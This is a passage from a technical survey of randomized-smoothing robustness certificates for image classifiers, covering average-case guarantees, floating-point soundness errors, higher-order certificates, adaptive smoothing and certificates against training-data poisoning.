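|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed stages | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| Sequence with powers of two | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| Betting sequence | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

These savings apply to a yes-or-no question about one radius. Both sequences still needed nearly 200,000 copies per image on average to measure p_A itself with an interval of width 0.01.

### Guarantees that hold only on average

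Two methods from 2026 reduce the cost much further by replacing the guarantee for each input with one for the average input.

RRISE, by Park and colleagues, trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict the class frequencies under noise from the clean image alone. The surrogate can overestimate p_A, so a one-time calibration measures by how much. For each image in a separate calibration set, it takes the surrogate's top probability and subtracts a Clopper-Pearson lower bound for that class. It picks an offset at least as large as nearly all of these differences. For a new image, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(surrogate's top probability − offset). Computing it takes one run of the surrogate and no noisy copies.

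The calibrated bound holds with probability at least 1 − β − γ, where β is the failure probability of each Clopper-Pearson bound and γ is the share of images on which the offset may be too small. This probability accounts for the random choice of both the new image and the calibration set. With a failure probability of 0.001, CERTIFY therefore fails on any given image at most once in a thousand runs on average, whereas RRISE may fail every time on the same image, as long as such images are rare. The new image must also come from the same distribution as the calibration images, which rules out images that an adversary has already altered.

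A positive radius guarantees that the surrogate agrees with g at x and that g's answer does not change within the radius. The surrogate's answer may still change there, so a system that uses only the surrogate for predictions has no guarantee under attack.

Park and colleagues report certified accuracy within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling with up to 10,000 copies. Preparing the training data requires a lot of sampling, so the method saves computation only after about 100,000 queries.

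Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the certificate with a proxy, a test that takes little compute and approves or rejects an input at one fixed radius. A simple proxy approves an input if the classifier's top score exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using unlabelled calibration images so that the false-approval rate stays below a chosen limit. A false approval occurs when the proxy approves an input even though an adversary has changed the prediction.

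This guarantee, unlike RRISE's, covers inputs that an adversary has already altered, because only the original clean image has to resemble the calibration images. One of their calibration methods uses the half-space bound to achieve this. To keep the rate below 5 percent after any perturbation of norm 0.14 with σ = 0.5, the method requires a rate of at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.28), or 2.7 percent, on noisy copies of clean images.

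The limit again applies to an average over inputs, calibration sets and noise, so the false-approval rate can be higher for a particular calibration set, and much higher for a particular class or kind of image. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested the proxy on ImageNet at radius 0.14, with a limit of 5 percent.

| Method | Inputs certified | Runs of the network per image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 70.06% | 2,000 |
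| Proxy alone | 56.11% | 51 |
| Proxy, then smoothing if it rejects | 72.35% | 829 |

Of the 51 runs, 50 determine the predicted class and one is used for the proxy. The combined method certifies 2.29 percentage points more images than ordinary smoothing, and this difference equals the error rate reported for the proxy. The full certificate did not cover these extra images, so they are not a gain in robustness. The combined method therefore also has only the average guarantee, although it uses the full certificate for every image that the proxy rejects.

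### Rounding errors in the radius

All of these guarantees assume exact arithmetic, but computers store most numbers in floating-point format, with a fixed number of significant digits. Rounding can make a certificate false in two ways, and η accounts for neither.

A program can compute too large a radius from a correct formula. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) searched for perturbations just inside the computed radius that change the prediction. It started with random linear classifiers with up to 100 inputs, for which the exact radius is the distance to the boundary. The attack succeeded in about half of the cases when ordinary floating-point arithmetic was also used to compute the size of the perturbation, and in about 5 percent when a guaranteed upper bound on that size was used instead.

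Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius does not reliably fix the problem, because the error depends on the data and the model. Jin and colleagues constructed cases with errors as large as 1,000. They instead use interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with a range that must contain the true value and rounds the ends outwards at each step. The lower end of the final range is a sound radius. With this change, the attack success rate on random linear classifiers fell to zero.

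They also report success rates of up to 21 percent against randomized smoothing on MNIST, but Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this result and suggest that sampling error may explain it. The attack apparently accepted any change in the majority vote among noisy copies, without testing whether the new majority was statistically significant. It also tried many perturbations in turn, which made a chance change in the majority more likely.

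### Noise that reveals the clean input

Voráček and Hein found a more serious problem in the addition of the noise. When a computer adds a small random number to a pixel value of 0.82, rounding discards the number's last digits, but adding the same number to 0 keeps them all. Some noisy copies of 0 therefore have final digits that no noisy copy of 0.82 can have, and a base classifier can use those digits to tell the two inputs apart.

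The example has a single pixel and σ = 0.5. The base classifier subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds it back, and outputs class 1 if the result exactly equals the input. It output class 1 for all 100,000 noisy copies of the clean value 210/255, which certifies a radius of 1.26 with a simple bound on p_A and 1.9 with Clopper-Pearson. It output class 1 for 46 percent of the noisy copies of 0, so the smoothed prediction is different there. The two values are 0.82 apart, which is less than either radius, so both certificates are false.

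The error affects all three proofs, because each relies on the likelihood ratio of Gaussian noise, which is finite everywhere. With rounding, the perturbed input can produce values that the clean input cannot, and the ratio at those values is infinite, as with uniform noise. An image has thousands of pixel values, and each provides a little evidence of which input a noisy copy came from. Voráček and Hein estimate that a typical CIFAR-10 image can be altered, by at most 2/255 per pixel value, so that a noisy copy of the original has only about a 2 in 10 million chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the altered image.

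They used this effect to build a classifier that predicts the correct class with a certified radius of 3 on each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, although for each image a perturbation of norm 1 or less changes the prediction. The classifier has to store the test images, so nobody would train it by accident. But a dishonest manufacturer who knew a regulator's test set could use one to obtain false certificates.

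The fix is to round every noisy pixel value to the grid of ordinary brightness levels before the network receives it. Rounding then counts as part of the base classifier, so the theorem still applies. To avoid errors in the noise generator as well, Voráček and Hein draw the rounded value directly. They compute the probability of each brightness level to high precision and use uniformly random 64-bit integers to choose a level.

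Using the same noise draws for all images increased certification time from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, while fresh draws for every image increased it to 31.7 seconds. With shared draws, each certificate is still valid, but failures on different images are no longer independent. Certified accuracy on ordinary networks hardly changed, so Voráček and Hein found no sign that earlier results for such networks were substantially wrong. In the one-pixel example, the repaired procedure certifies a radius of 0.6, which no longer reaches the value 0.

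## Larger radii from more information about the classifier

Taking more samples brings the computed radius closer to σΦ⁻¹(p_A) but never past it. At that distance, the top class loses its majority if the base classifier is a half-space with the same p_A, which we cannot rule out from p_A alone. A trained network may be very different from a half-space, and its true radius can then be several times as large.

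Suppose a base classifier outputs class A inside a ball around x and class B outside it. The input has 3,072 coordinates, like a CIFAR-10 image, and the ball is just large enough that p_A = 0.9. The tight certificate gives a radius of 1.28σ, but the smoothed prediction doesn't change until the perturbation's norm reaches about 10σ. In so many dimensions, almost every noise vector has a norm near 55.4σ and is nearly perpendicular to any given perturbation. By Pythagoras' theorem, a perturbation of norm 10σ increases a typical noisy copy's distance from x only from 55.4σ to 56.3σ, which is the ball's radius. The half-space classifier's errors all lie in one direction, so a much smaller perturbation in that direction changes the smoothed prediction.

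Cohen and colleagues looked for such a gap by attacking their smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. For each test image that it classified correctly with a certified radius R, they used a form of gradient descent to search for a class change at distances beyond R. The attack succeeded on some images, which puts an upper limit on their true radii. Its failures on the others prove nothing, because a stronger attack might succeed.

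Certifying a radius larger than σΦ⁻¹(p_A) requires another measurement of the base classifier, which is added to the worst-case problem as a constraint. Fewer classifiers then satisfy all the constraints, so the lowest possible probability of class A can only rise or stay the same. If the base classifier outputs a single class, p_A and p_B already describe how often it errs under the noise, so the new measurement has to show where those errors occur.

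### The slope of the smoothed probability

One such measurement is the gradient of class A's smoothed probability at x. Its norm is the steepest slope at x, which the Lipschitz proof showed is at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A))/σ. Only a half-space reaches this maximum, so a smaller slope rules the half-space out. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) and *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) independently derived the resulting ℓ2 certificate.

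The new worst case follows from Lagrange's method. With p_A as the only constraint, the least robust classifier outputs class A wherever the likelihood ratio is below a constant. The slope adds a second constraint, on the average position t of the copies in class A, and the constant becomes a straight line:

class A where exp(μt − μ²/2) ≤ λ₁ + λ₂t

An exponential curve crosses a straight line at most twice, so class A now fills a slab between two parallel planes, at t = c₁ and t = c₂. Two equations determine the planes, and a third gives the probability of class A after the shift:

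Φ(c₂) − Φ(c₁) = p_A

φ(c₂) − φ(c₁) = σ · slope

lowest(v) = Φ(c₂ − μ) − Φ(c₁ − μ)

The certified radius is the distance at which the last line falls to one half. The table gives values calculated from these equations.

| p_A | Radius from p_A alone | Slope at half its maximum | Slope of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.39σ | 0.68σ |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 1.43σ | 1.64σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.43σ | 2.58σ |

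The gain is large only for uncertain predictions. With p_A = 0.9 and a slope of zero, the slab runs from −1.645 to 1.645 and leaves 5 percent of the copies on each side. An adversary can move towards only one side, so the radius is nearly the same as for p_A = 0.95. Two error regions that balance each other are enough to make the slope zero, even if errors don't surround x on all sides. The ball classifier also has a slope of zero at its centre, but this certificate gives it a radius of only 1.64σ, when its true radius is 10σ.

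Levine and colleagues prove that the certificate is tight given p_A and the slope, so they present the small gain as a negative result.

### Perturbations in particular directions

The slope is more useful against perturbations restricted to certain directions. When the slope is near its maximum, the base classifier must be almost a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the gradient. Knowing the slope then barely increases the certified ℓ2 radius, but it shows that perturbations parallel to the boundary are harmless at nearly any length. If the gradient has equal magnitude in all 3,072 coordinates, an adversary who changes only one coordinate must change it by √3072, or about 55, times the ℓ2 radius to reach the boundary.

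Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the certified region is convex and extends least in the direction opposite the gradient. The ℓ1 radius therefore depends on the coordinate with the largest gradient. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they report marginal gains for general ℓ2 perturbations, but substantial gains for ℓ1 perturbations and for ℓ2 perturbations of the red channel only. Their ℓ1 radii remain smaller than those from uniform noise, but uniform noise does poorly against ℓ2 perturbations.

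They also show that, under Gaussian noise, the smoothed probability is an analytic function, so its derivatives of all orders at x determine it everywhere. A certificate that used all of them would find the exact region in which class A keeps its majority. The known limits on smoothing in high dimension therefore do not apply to such certificates. The obstacle is the number of quantities to estimate. For a CIFAR-10 image, the second derivatives alone have about 4.7 million distinct entries.

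### The cost of estimating the slope

Even the first derivative takes many noisy copies to estimate. The gradient has to be estimated from the noise ξ, as the average of h · ξ divided by σ², where h is 1 for copies in class A and 0 for the rest. Back-propagation through the base classifier does not help, because a classifier that outputs a single class is flat except at its boundaries, where it jumps. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that the whole gradient vector requires 10 billion copies for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet image.

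The ℓ2 certificate needs only an upper bound on the gradient's norm. Levine and colleagues draw noisy copies in pairs and average the inner product of the two noise vectors, counting a pair as zero unless the classifier assigns both copies to class A. This average estimates the squared norm without estimating the vector, but its error still grows with the dimension d. At p_A = 0.9 and η = 0.001, their bound needs about 117,000 pairs per coordinate to distinguish a slope of zero from the maximum. That is 11 million copies for an image of 7 by 7 pixels and about 700 million for a CIFAR-10 image. Their experiments agree with this calculation: on handwritten digits reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, clear gains appeared only with 10 million copies or more.

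Mohapatra and colleagues use each copy more efficiently. They average the noise vectors within two separate batches and take the inner product of the two averages, which in effect compares every copy in one batch with every copy in the other. The number of copies needed then grows only as √d. They used 200,000 copies per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on ImageNet, compared with 100,000 in the ordinary procedure.

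### Opposite pairs of noisy copies

Levine and colleagues also propose Gaussian dipole smoothing, a measurement that takes less computation. For every noise vector ξ, they run the base classifier on both x + ξ and x − ξ. If the classifier is wrong on both points, no single perturbation can move the input towards both of them.

Let b be the probability that both copies come out as class A, and let o be the probability that the first does and the second does not, so that p_A = b + o. After a shift of μ, the probability of class A is at least

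Φ(Φ⁻¹(o) − μ) + Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 + b)/2) − μ) − Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 − b)/2) − μ)

With p_A = 0.9, the radius depends on how often errors occur opposite each other. If every error has another error opposite it, as in the ball classifier, the radius is 1.64σ, the same as for a slope of zero. If errors on the two sides are independent, it is 1.31σ. If no two errors are opposite each other, it is 1.28σ, and the extra measurement does not increase the radius.

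The number of samples needed does not depend on the dimension, but each draw of noise takes two runs of the network, and b and o each need their own share of the failure probability. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Levine and colleagues found modest improvements, mainly on images with small radii. The improvements were clearest with a million noisy copies per image. Large radii could shrink, typically by less than 1 percent.

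### Class probabilities under a second noise

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* measures how often the base classifier outputs class A under another noise distribution around the same input. The smoothed classifier still uses only the first noise, ξ. The second noise, ζ, serves only the proof. If p₂ is the probability of class A under ζ, the worst-case problem becomes

minimise P[f(x + v + ξ) = A] over all f

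subject to P[f(x + ξ) = A] = p_A and P[f(x + ζ) = A] = p₂

Let u and u₂ be the densities of the two noises around x, and u_v the density of the first noise around x + v. Lagrange's method again gives each constraint a price, and the least robust classifier outputs

class A where u_v(z) < λ₁u(z) + λ₂u₂(z)

The dual problem is to find multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ for which this region has probability p_A under the first noise and p₂ under the second. The paper proves strong duality, meaning that the dual's optimal value equals the true minimum whenever both problems have a solution. The certificate is therefore tight given p_A and p₂. For the noise distributions in the paper, the probabilities reduce to one-dimensional integrals, so binary searches can find both multipliers and then the radius.

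In the ball example, a suitable second noise certifies the full radius. Let ζ be the Gaussian noise restricted to vectors that land inside the ball. Then p₂ = 1, so class A must fill the ball. The ball accounts for all of p_A = 0.9, so class B must fill the rest of the space. Only one classifier satisfies both constraints, so the certified radius is the true one, about 10σ. The paper proves this for every two-class base classifier if the second noise covers exactly the region of one class, but nobody knows that region for a neural network.

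### A radius that grows with the dimension

The paper's main theorem replaces exact knowledge of the region with an assumption called concentration, under which the base classifier makes no errors inside a ball around x that contains a fixed share of ordinary Gaussian noise, such as half. The certified ℓ2 radius is then at least 0.02σ√d for large enough d. For an ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.5, this bound is 3.9. Dividing an ℓ2 radius by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius, so the ℓ∞ radius no longer shrinks as images get larger.

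The theorem requires a different noise for the smoothed classifier itself, a generalised Gaussian that has the same average squared norm, σ²d, but puts more of its draws close to x. The argument has three steps:

1. Nearly all ordinary Gaussian noise vectors have a norm close to σ√d, so the error-free ball has about that radius.
2. The norms of the generalised Gaussian vary widely, and their median is below σ√d. With the settings that the paper uses on ImageNet, about 57 percent of the copies fall inside the ball.
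3. A perturbation is nearly perpendicular to the noise. If its norm is a small enough fraction of σ√d, more than half of the copies stay inside the ball, and class A keeps its majority.

The second step fails with ordinary Gaussian noise, and the paper proves that under the same assumption no certificate can then guarantee a radius that grows in proportion to √d.

Taken literally, concentration is a very strong assumption. For ImageNet at σ = 0.5, the ball has a radius of about 194. A photograph that differs from x by 0.3 at every colour value is 116 away, so the ball would contain many photographs of other classes. A base classifier that recognises them assigns other classes to parts of the ball. Sampling would almost never hit regions that small, which is consistent with the paper's report that a well-trained ImageNet network may satisfy the assumption for a significant portion of inputs.

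Sampling, however, can show only that class B almost never occurs under the second noise, which is much weaker than showing that it never does. In the ball example, if 100,000 draws of the second noise all come out as class A, this proves only that p₂ is at least 0.99993. A classifier that meets this bound could still have another region of class B inside the ball, beyond t = 3.8 in some direction, and a perturbation of about 3.8σ would then give class B the majority. The certificate therefore cannot exceed 3.8σ, although the true radius is 10σ. Simulations in the paper also show that sampling error quickly suppresses the √d growth.

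Some of the gain remains with 100,000 samples, where the method certified consistently larger radii than the Neyman-Pearson certificate on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The radii increased further with 200,000 to 800,000 samples. The paper describes the gains from gradients as marginal by comparison.

### Better formulas and better base classifiers

Certified accuracy can rise because a proof certifies larger radii for the same network or because the network improves. The 2019 ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues show the most that a better proof could add. Each row uses the noise level that gave the highest certified accuracy at that radius.

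| Radius | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy | Most a better proof could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 18 points |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 20 points |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 38 points |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 32 points |

The last column is the difference between the two accuracies, because no certificate can correct a wrong prediction. At radius 0.5, knowing the slope would close only part of that gap. The Neyman-Pearson formula certifies this radius if the classifier errs on at most 2.3 percent of noisy copies, and this limit rises to 4.6 percent if the slope is known to be zero.

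Training can raise both accuracies. The adversarial training of Salman and colleagues raised certified accuracy at radius 2 from 19 to 28 percent without changing the radius formula. The classifiers of Cohen and colleagues reached 28 percent only at a radius of about 1.5, so adversarial training extended the radius at that accuracy by about a third. By contrast, perfect knowledge of the slope extends the radius by at most 11 percent for a confident prediction with p_A = 0.99.

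*UniCR* (Hong, Wang and Hong, 2022) instead tunes the shape of the noise distribution to the data and the type of perturbation. It reports improvements of up to 38.78 percent over earlier methods in the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. The proof still uses only p_A and p_B, so this gain does not come from more information about the classifier. The radius is also approximate, because it comes from a numerical search for the smallest perturbation that could change the prediction. If the search misses that perturbation, the reported radius is too large.

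The 2025 paper *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* combines the two kinds of progress by using a Lipschitz limit on the base classifier in the proof. This limit comes from the network's weights, so it needs no extra samples, but the method no longer applies to arbitrary networks. In 2020, Levine and colleagues considered Lipschitz networks as a way to make gradients easier to estimate, but rejected them because they would defeat the purpose of smoothing.

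### Certificates and security

A larger radius does not show that certificates make a deployed system secure. Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. Attacked inputs can also receive certificates, so a certificate does not show whether an attack has taken place. In their view, the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a system can act on.

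They also warn that operators who take a certificate as a guarantee of safety may neglect other protections, and that an attacker can learn from a certificate where no class change exists, which narrows the search for one. To limit the second risk, they recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. Mohapatra and colleagues had also warned about false confidence in 2020, because a model can be highly robust and consistently wrong.

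The best reply is that a defender may not need to detect the attack. Suppose an adversary can change an image by at most 0.3, and the system certifies the image it receives at radius 0.5. The original image lies within 0.3 of the received one, so both have the same prediction, and any attack left the prediction unchanged. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant when the attacker's largest possible change is within the certified radius, but object that the prediction may still be wrong.

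Certified accuracy on labelled test images addresses that objection, at least on average. The constant classifier in their example certifies every image, but its certified accuracy on ImageNet would be about 0.1 percent. Secrecy also offers limited protection, because anyone who can run the base classifier on noisy copies of an image can compute the certificate themselves.

The reply depends on the limit to the adversary's budget, and on this point Cullen and colleagues have the stronger case. A sticker that covers 1 percent of a 224 by 224 image and changes each colour value there by half its range has an ℓ2 norm of about 19, while the largest ImageNet radius in the table is 3.

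## Certificates for several random steps and for poisoned training data

The certificates so far cover noise that the defender adds once, when a trained network makes a prediction. Some defences make several noisy observations of an image and use the first to choose what the next one shows. Training can also be random, and an adversary may alter training examples as well as the test image. The worst-case problem is the same, but the likelihood ratio now has to cover all the random steps together.

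When the steps are independent, their ratios multiply, as for an image with text, so the logarithms of the ratios add. The Neyman-Pearson proof needs the probability that this sum exceeds a threshold. This probability is easy to compute for Gaussian steps because each logarithm is normally distributed, and so is their sum. Saxena and colleagues point out that for most other combinations, the distribution of the sum has no usable formula.

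Random training makes the ratio even harder to compute. Suppose a defence trains each network on 100 examples, drawn with replacement from 60,000, and adds noise to them. The density of the noisy training set is an average over all 60,000¹⁰⁰ possible draws, so evaluating it at even a single point is infeasible.

### Rules for combining bounds

Privacy guarantees and divergences avoid the joint ratio. One bounds each step separately and then combines the bounds with one of three rules:

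- Rényi divergences of the same order add up. The power r^α of a product is the product of the powers, averages of independent factors multiply, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum.
- Gaussian shifts combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …).
- Privacy profiles combine numerically. For each step, a program stores the distribution of the log-likelihood ratio, called the privacy loss distribution, and convolves these distributions to get that of the sum.

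The combined profile then follows from an average over the noisy clean input:

δ(ε) = E_clean[max(1 − e^(ε − L), 0)]

where L is the logarithm of the clean density divided by the perturbed density, summed over all steps. The program has to round the values of L to a grid. Saxena and colleagues use a method that makes the computed profile an upper bound on the true one, so the certificate stays sound. A finer grid reduces the loss.

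The Rényi rule is exact for independent steps, but a certificate based on it still has the Rényi proof's usual loss. The profile rule keeps the whole trade-off function.

### Two noisy versions of one image

Suppose a classifier receives two noisy versions of an image, with σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 0.75. A perturbation of norm 0.3 causes shifts of 0.3 and 0.4, which combine to 0.5. A single noisy version with σ = 0.6 would give the same shift. In general, the equivalent σ satisfies

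1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

At p_A = 0.9 with two classes, the radius is 0.6 × 1.282 = 0.769. This radius is exact because a weighted average of 36 percent of the first version and 64 percent of the second has noise with a standard deviation of exactly 0.6 and keeps all their information about the image.

The Rényi divergences of the two steps, α · 0.3²/2 and α · 0.4²/2, add up to α · 0.5²/2, so the sum is exact as well. But the Rényi certificate gives a radius of only 0.619 for this divergence. Adding the shifts, 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, would be sound but reduce the exact radius to 0.549.

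### A second step that depends on the first

A defence could use the first noisy version to decide how to process the second. The perturbation then affects the result through both the noisy images and the decision. Some earlier defences chose the noise level for each test image and applied the ordinary radius formula as if that level were fixed. This is unsound, because the perturbed image might receive a different noise level. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) identifies this error in the version of UniCR that adapts to each test input.

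They solve the problem with f-differential privacy, which allows each step to depend on the noisy outputs of earlier ones. Step i must have a shift of at most ‖v‖/σᵢ whatever those outputs were. The rule for Gaussian shifts then still holds, and the radius is

R = (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) / (2√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …))

This is the same radius as for independent steps with the same noise, so the adaptivity costs nothing.

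Lyu and colleagues apply this to ℓ∞ perturbations of at most s per pixel value. Their defence has three steps:

1. Add noise of standard deviation σ₁ to the image. A small network reads the result and outputs a mask w, with a weight between 0 and 1 for each of the d pixel values.
2. Multiply the original image by the mask and add noise of standard deviation σ₂‖w‖/√d.
3. Average the two noisy images, with weights that minimise the remaining noise, and pass the result to the base classifier.

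In the second step, the perturbation has norm at most s‖w‖ after masking. The noise also scales with ‖w‖, so the shift is at most s√d/σ₂ for every mask. A perturbation that changes every pixel value by s reaches the maximum shift in both steps. The certificate is therefore tight for this design, given only p_A and p_B.

The ℓ∞ radius still contains the factor 1/√d. Masking helps by raising p_A, because the base classifier receives a less noisy image. When a total noise level of σ = 0.5 is split equally between the two steps, σ₁ = σ₂ = 0.707. If the mask keeps one ninth of the pixels, the noise in the second step falls to 0.236, and the kept pixels have noise of 0.224 after averaging. If the mask keeps every pixel, the noise after averaging is 0.5, as in ordinary smoothing. Masking does not help against ℓ2 perturbations, because the adversary can put the whole change into pixels that the mask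 keeps.

### Experiments with adaptive masks

Lyu and colleagues tested the mask by placing 32×32-pixel CIFAR-10 images at random positions along the edges of larger, irrelevant backgrounds. The table gives the accuracy on unattacked images at σ = 1. The fixed mask is the same for every image, and UniCR adapts only during training.

| Width of whole image | Ordinary smoothing | Fixed mask | UniCR | Adaptive mask |
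|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 48.0% | 47.3% | 46.1% | 49.3% |
| 48 pixels | 42.5% | 45.1% | 44.3% | 47.6% |
| 64 pixels | 41.3% | 40.0% | 42.2% | 50.4% |
| 96 pixels | 33.8% | 36.9% | 41.3% | 56.3% |

An earlier sound method, which adapts only the noise level, reached 10.4 percent at a width of 96. The tests used only 200 images, so the differences in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the 15-point lead in the last row is too large for that. The benchmark favours the newer method because eight ninths of each image in the last row is background by design.

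A more natural task was to classify whether the mouth in a photograph of a face was slightly open. Random cropping changed the mouth's position, so no fixed mask could isolate it. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.004, about one step on the 256-level brightness scale, rose from 45.0 to 79.3 percent. On ImageNet the gains were small, from 48.9 to 50.5 percent at radius 0.001 with σ = 0.5, and from 21.7 to 23.1 percent at radius 0.005 with σ = 1. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 26 seconds instead of 12.

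*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) extends the approach to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. The method starts from pure noise and guides each step towards the input image. Each step also adds new noise, which gives it its own privacy guarantee. The strength of these guarantees may depend on earlier steps, which the rule for fixed shifts does not allow. The method therefore uses a privacy filter, which keeps the combined guarantee within a limit set in advance.

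### An early certificate for poisoned training data

In a poisoning attack, the adversary alters the training data. In a backdoor attack, the adversary also adds a trigger to the test image, such as a small pattern that the poisoned network has learned to associate with a chosen class. Smoothing can cover both attacks if we treat the training set and the test image as one input. The certificate then bounds how many training examples an adversary can change, and by how much, without changing the prediction.

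*CRFL* did this in 2021 for federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model and send only their parameter updates to a server. In its threat model, several malicious clients train on backdoored examples and all attack in the same round, scaling up their updates to increase their influence. After each round, the server clips the norm of the model's parameters to a limit ρ and adds Gaussian noise. At test time, CRFL adds noise to many copies of the final model and takes a majority vote of their predictions. This requires only one training run, whereas RAB, an earlier defence, trains a separate model on each noisy copy of the training set.

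The certificate tracks the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the clean and the poisoned model from the attack to the final vote, and later rounds can only reduce it. After clipping, any two models are at most 2ρ apart, so once noise of standard deviation σ is added, the total variation distance between them is at most 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1. By a standard inequality, each later round multiplies the divergence by at most this factor. At ρ = σ the factor is 0.68, and ten rounds would reduce the divergence to about 2 percent of its initial value.

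But noise that strong would be useless for a large network, because with a million parameters the noise vector would be about a thousand times as long as the parameter vector. At ρ = 5σ, where the noise is still very strong, the factor is already above 0.999999, so later rounds hardly reduce the bound.

*CRFL* gives a simple rule but not an exact one, because its Kullback-Leibler proof is not tight even for a single Gaussian step. Sampling loosens the bound further, because *CRFL* estimates p_A with Hoeffding's inequality. If 1,000 noisy models all agree and η = 0.001, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.941 on p_A, while the Clopper-Pearson interval gives 0.993.

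### Private training with noise at inference

Saxena and colleagues train with DP-SGD, a differentially private version of gradient descent that limits the influence of each training example. Each step includes each example with a small probability γ (subsampling), clips the gradient of each included example to a maximum norm, sums the gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ times that norm. An altered example has no effect on a step that leaves it out.

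In the threat model, the adversary can add or remove up to K training examples in total and change the test image by a limited ℓ2 norm. The procedure trains many networks with DP-SGD and runs them on noisy copies of the test image. The certificate takes four steps:

1. Split the K changes into additions and removals, which gives K + 1 cases.
2. For each case, replace one training step by a pair of one-dimensional distributions that are at least as easy to tell apart. The clean one is a Gaussian centred on i, where i is the number of removed examples that the step happened to include. The poisoned one is centred on −j, where j is the number of added examples included.
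3. Convolve the privacy losses of all training steps and of the noise on the test image.
4. Apply the robustness test for privacy profiles to every case.

For training alone, Saxena and colleagues prove that this certificate is tight, apart from the rounding. In their proof, the base classifier may use the noisy gradient from every training step. A real network's prediction depends only on the final weights, so its true robustness may be much greater.

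They trained on CIFAR-10 with σ = 3 and γ = 128/50,000, starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet. They observe that a subsampled step at these settings behaves much like Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ/γ, or about 1,170, which allows a rough estimate of the certificate. Eight passes over the data take about 3,125 steps, so changing K examples causes a combined shift of about K × √3,125/1,170, or 0.048K. At p_A = 0.9, the limit of 1.282 allows about 26 changed examples out of 50,000. If the adversary also changes the test image by a norm equal to the inference noise, that change contributes a shift of 1, leaving √(1.282² − 1²) = 0.80 for the training data, or about 16 examples.

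Saxena and colleagues compared their method with an earlier Rényi certificate for DP-SGD by Liu and colleagues (2023) and found an error in the certificate's proof, which assumes that K changed examples can move the sum of the gradients no further than one example can. The corrected version assumes that whenever a step includes any of the K examples, it includes all of them. With K = 26, a step includes at least one of them about 6 percent of the time, and usually only one, but the corrected bound still allows for a jump 26 times as large as one example can cause.

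Their plots show higher certified accuracy with privacy profiles than with Rényi accounting. The Rényi bound also treats groups of examples more crudely, so the plots don't show how much of the gap comes from using Rényi divergence itself.

To certify against an adversary who slightly alters training images instead of adding or removing them, the method adds noise to the images before DP-SGD. The certificate then multiplies the profile for replaced examples by the total variation distance between the clean and altered images under that noise. This product is an upper bound, so the certificate is no longer exact.

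### Partitioned ensembles

Deep Partition Aggregation divides the training set into N separate parts, trains one network on each, and takes a majority vote. Each changed example affects at most one part, so K changes affect at most K of the N networks. Saxena and colleagues treat the vote as a random choice of one network, which gives a simple rule for adding noise to the test image. If δ(ε) is the profile of that noise, the combined profile is

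K/N + (1 − K/N) · δ(ε)

With Gaussian noise and a shift of μ, the lowest possible probability of class A is

(1 − K/N) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − (1 − p_A)/(1 − K/N)) − μ)

In the worst case, the K affected networks all vote for class A before the attack and for another class after it. All the original errors then come from the other networks, for which a half-space is again the least robust classifier. With 100 networks and p_A = 0.9, the radius for the test image is 1.282σ if no training example changes, 1.081σ if 10 change, 0.832σ if 20 change and 0.502σ if 30 change. The combination needs no numerical convolution and does not loosen the bound.

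Saxena and colleagues tested both kinds of training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against joint attacks, with 100 or more networks in the ensembles. DP-SGD also needs many networks, because each independent estimate of the vote requires another training run.

### Subsampling with noisy features and labels

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, by Rose and Oprea, limits how many training examples the adversary can alter and how much it can change each image, each label, and the test image. The adversary can replace examples but not add or remove any. The defence draws a small random sample of the training set, called a bag, adds noise to its images and possibly its labels, and trains a network on it. It repeats this thousands of times and takes a vote over the networks' predictions on noisy copies of the test image.

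To avoid the huge average over all bags, Rose and Oprea compare each clean bag with the altered bag that contains the same positions in the training set. Every f-divergence is jointly convex, which means that the divergence between two such averages is at most the average of the divergences between the pairs. For Gaussian noise, only the number s of altered examples in the bag matters. With bags of k examples, m altered examples among n, and a change of norm at most c to each, the bound is

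τ = Σ P(s) · D(c√s/σ), summed over s = 0 to k

Here P(s) is the binomial probability of drawing s altered examples, and D(μ) is the divergence between two Gaussians with shift μ. To include a trigger of norm c′ on the test image, we replace c√s with √(c²s + c′²). We use the results as limits in the convex program for f-divergences.

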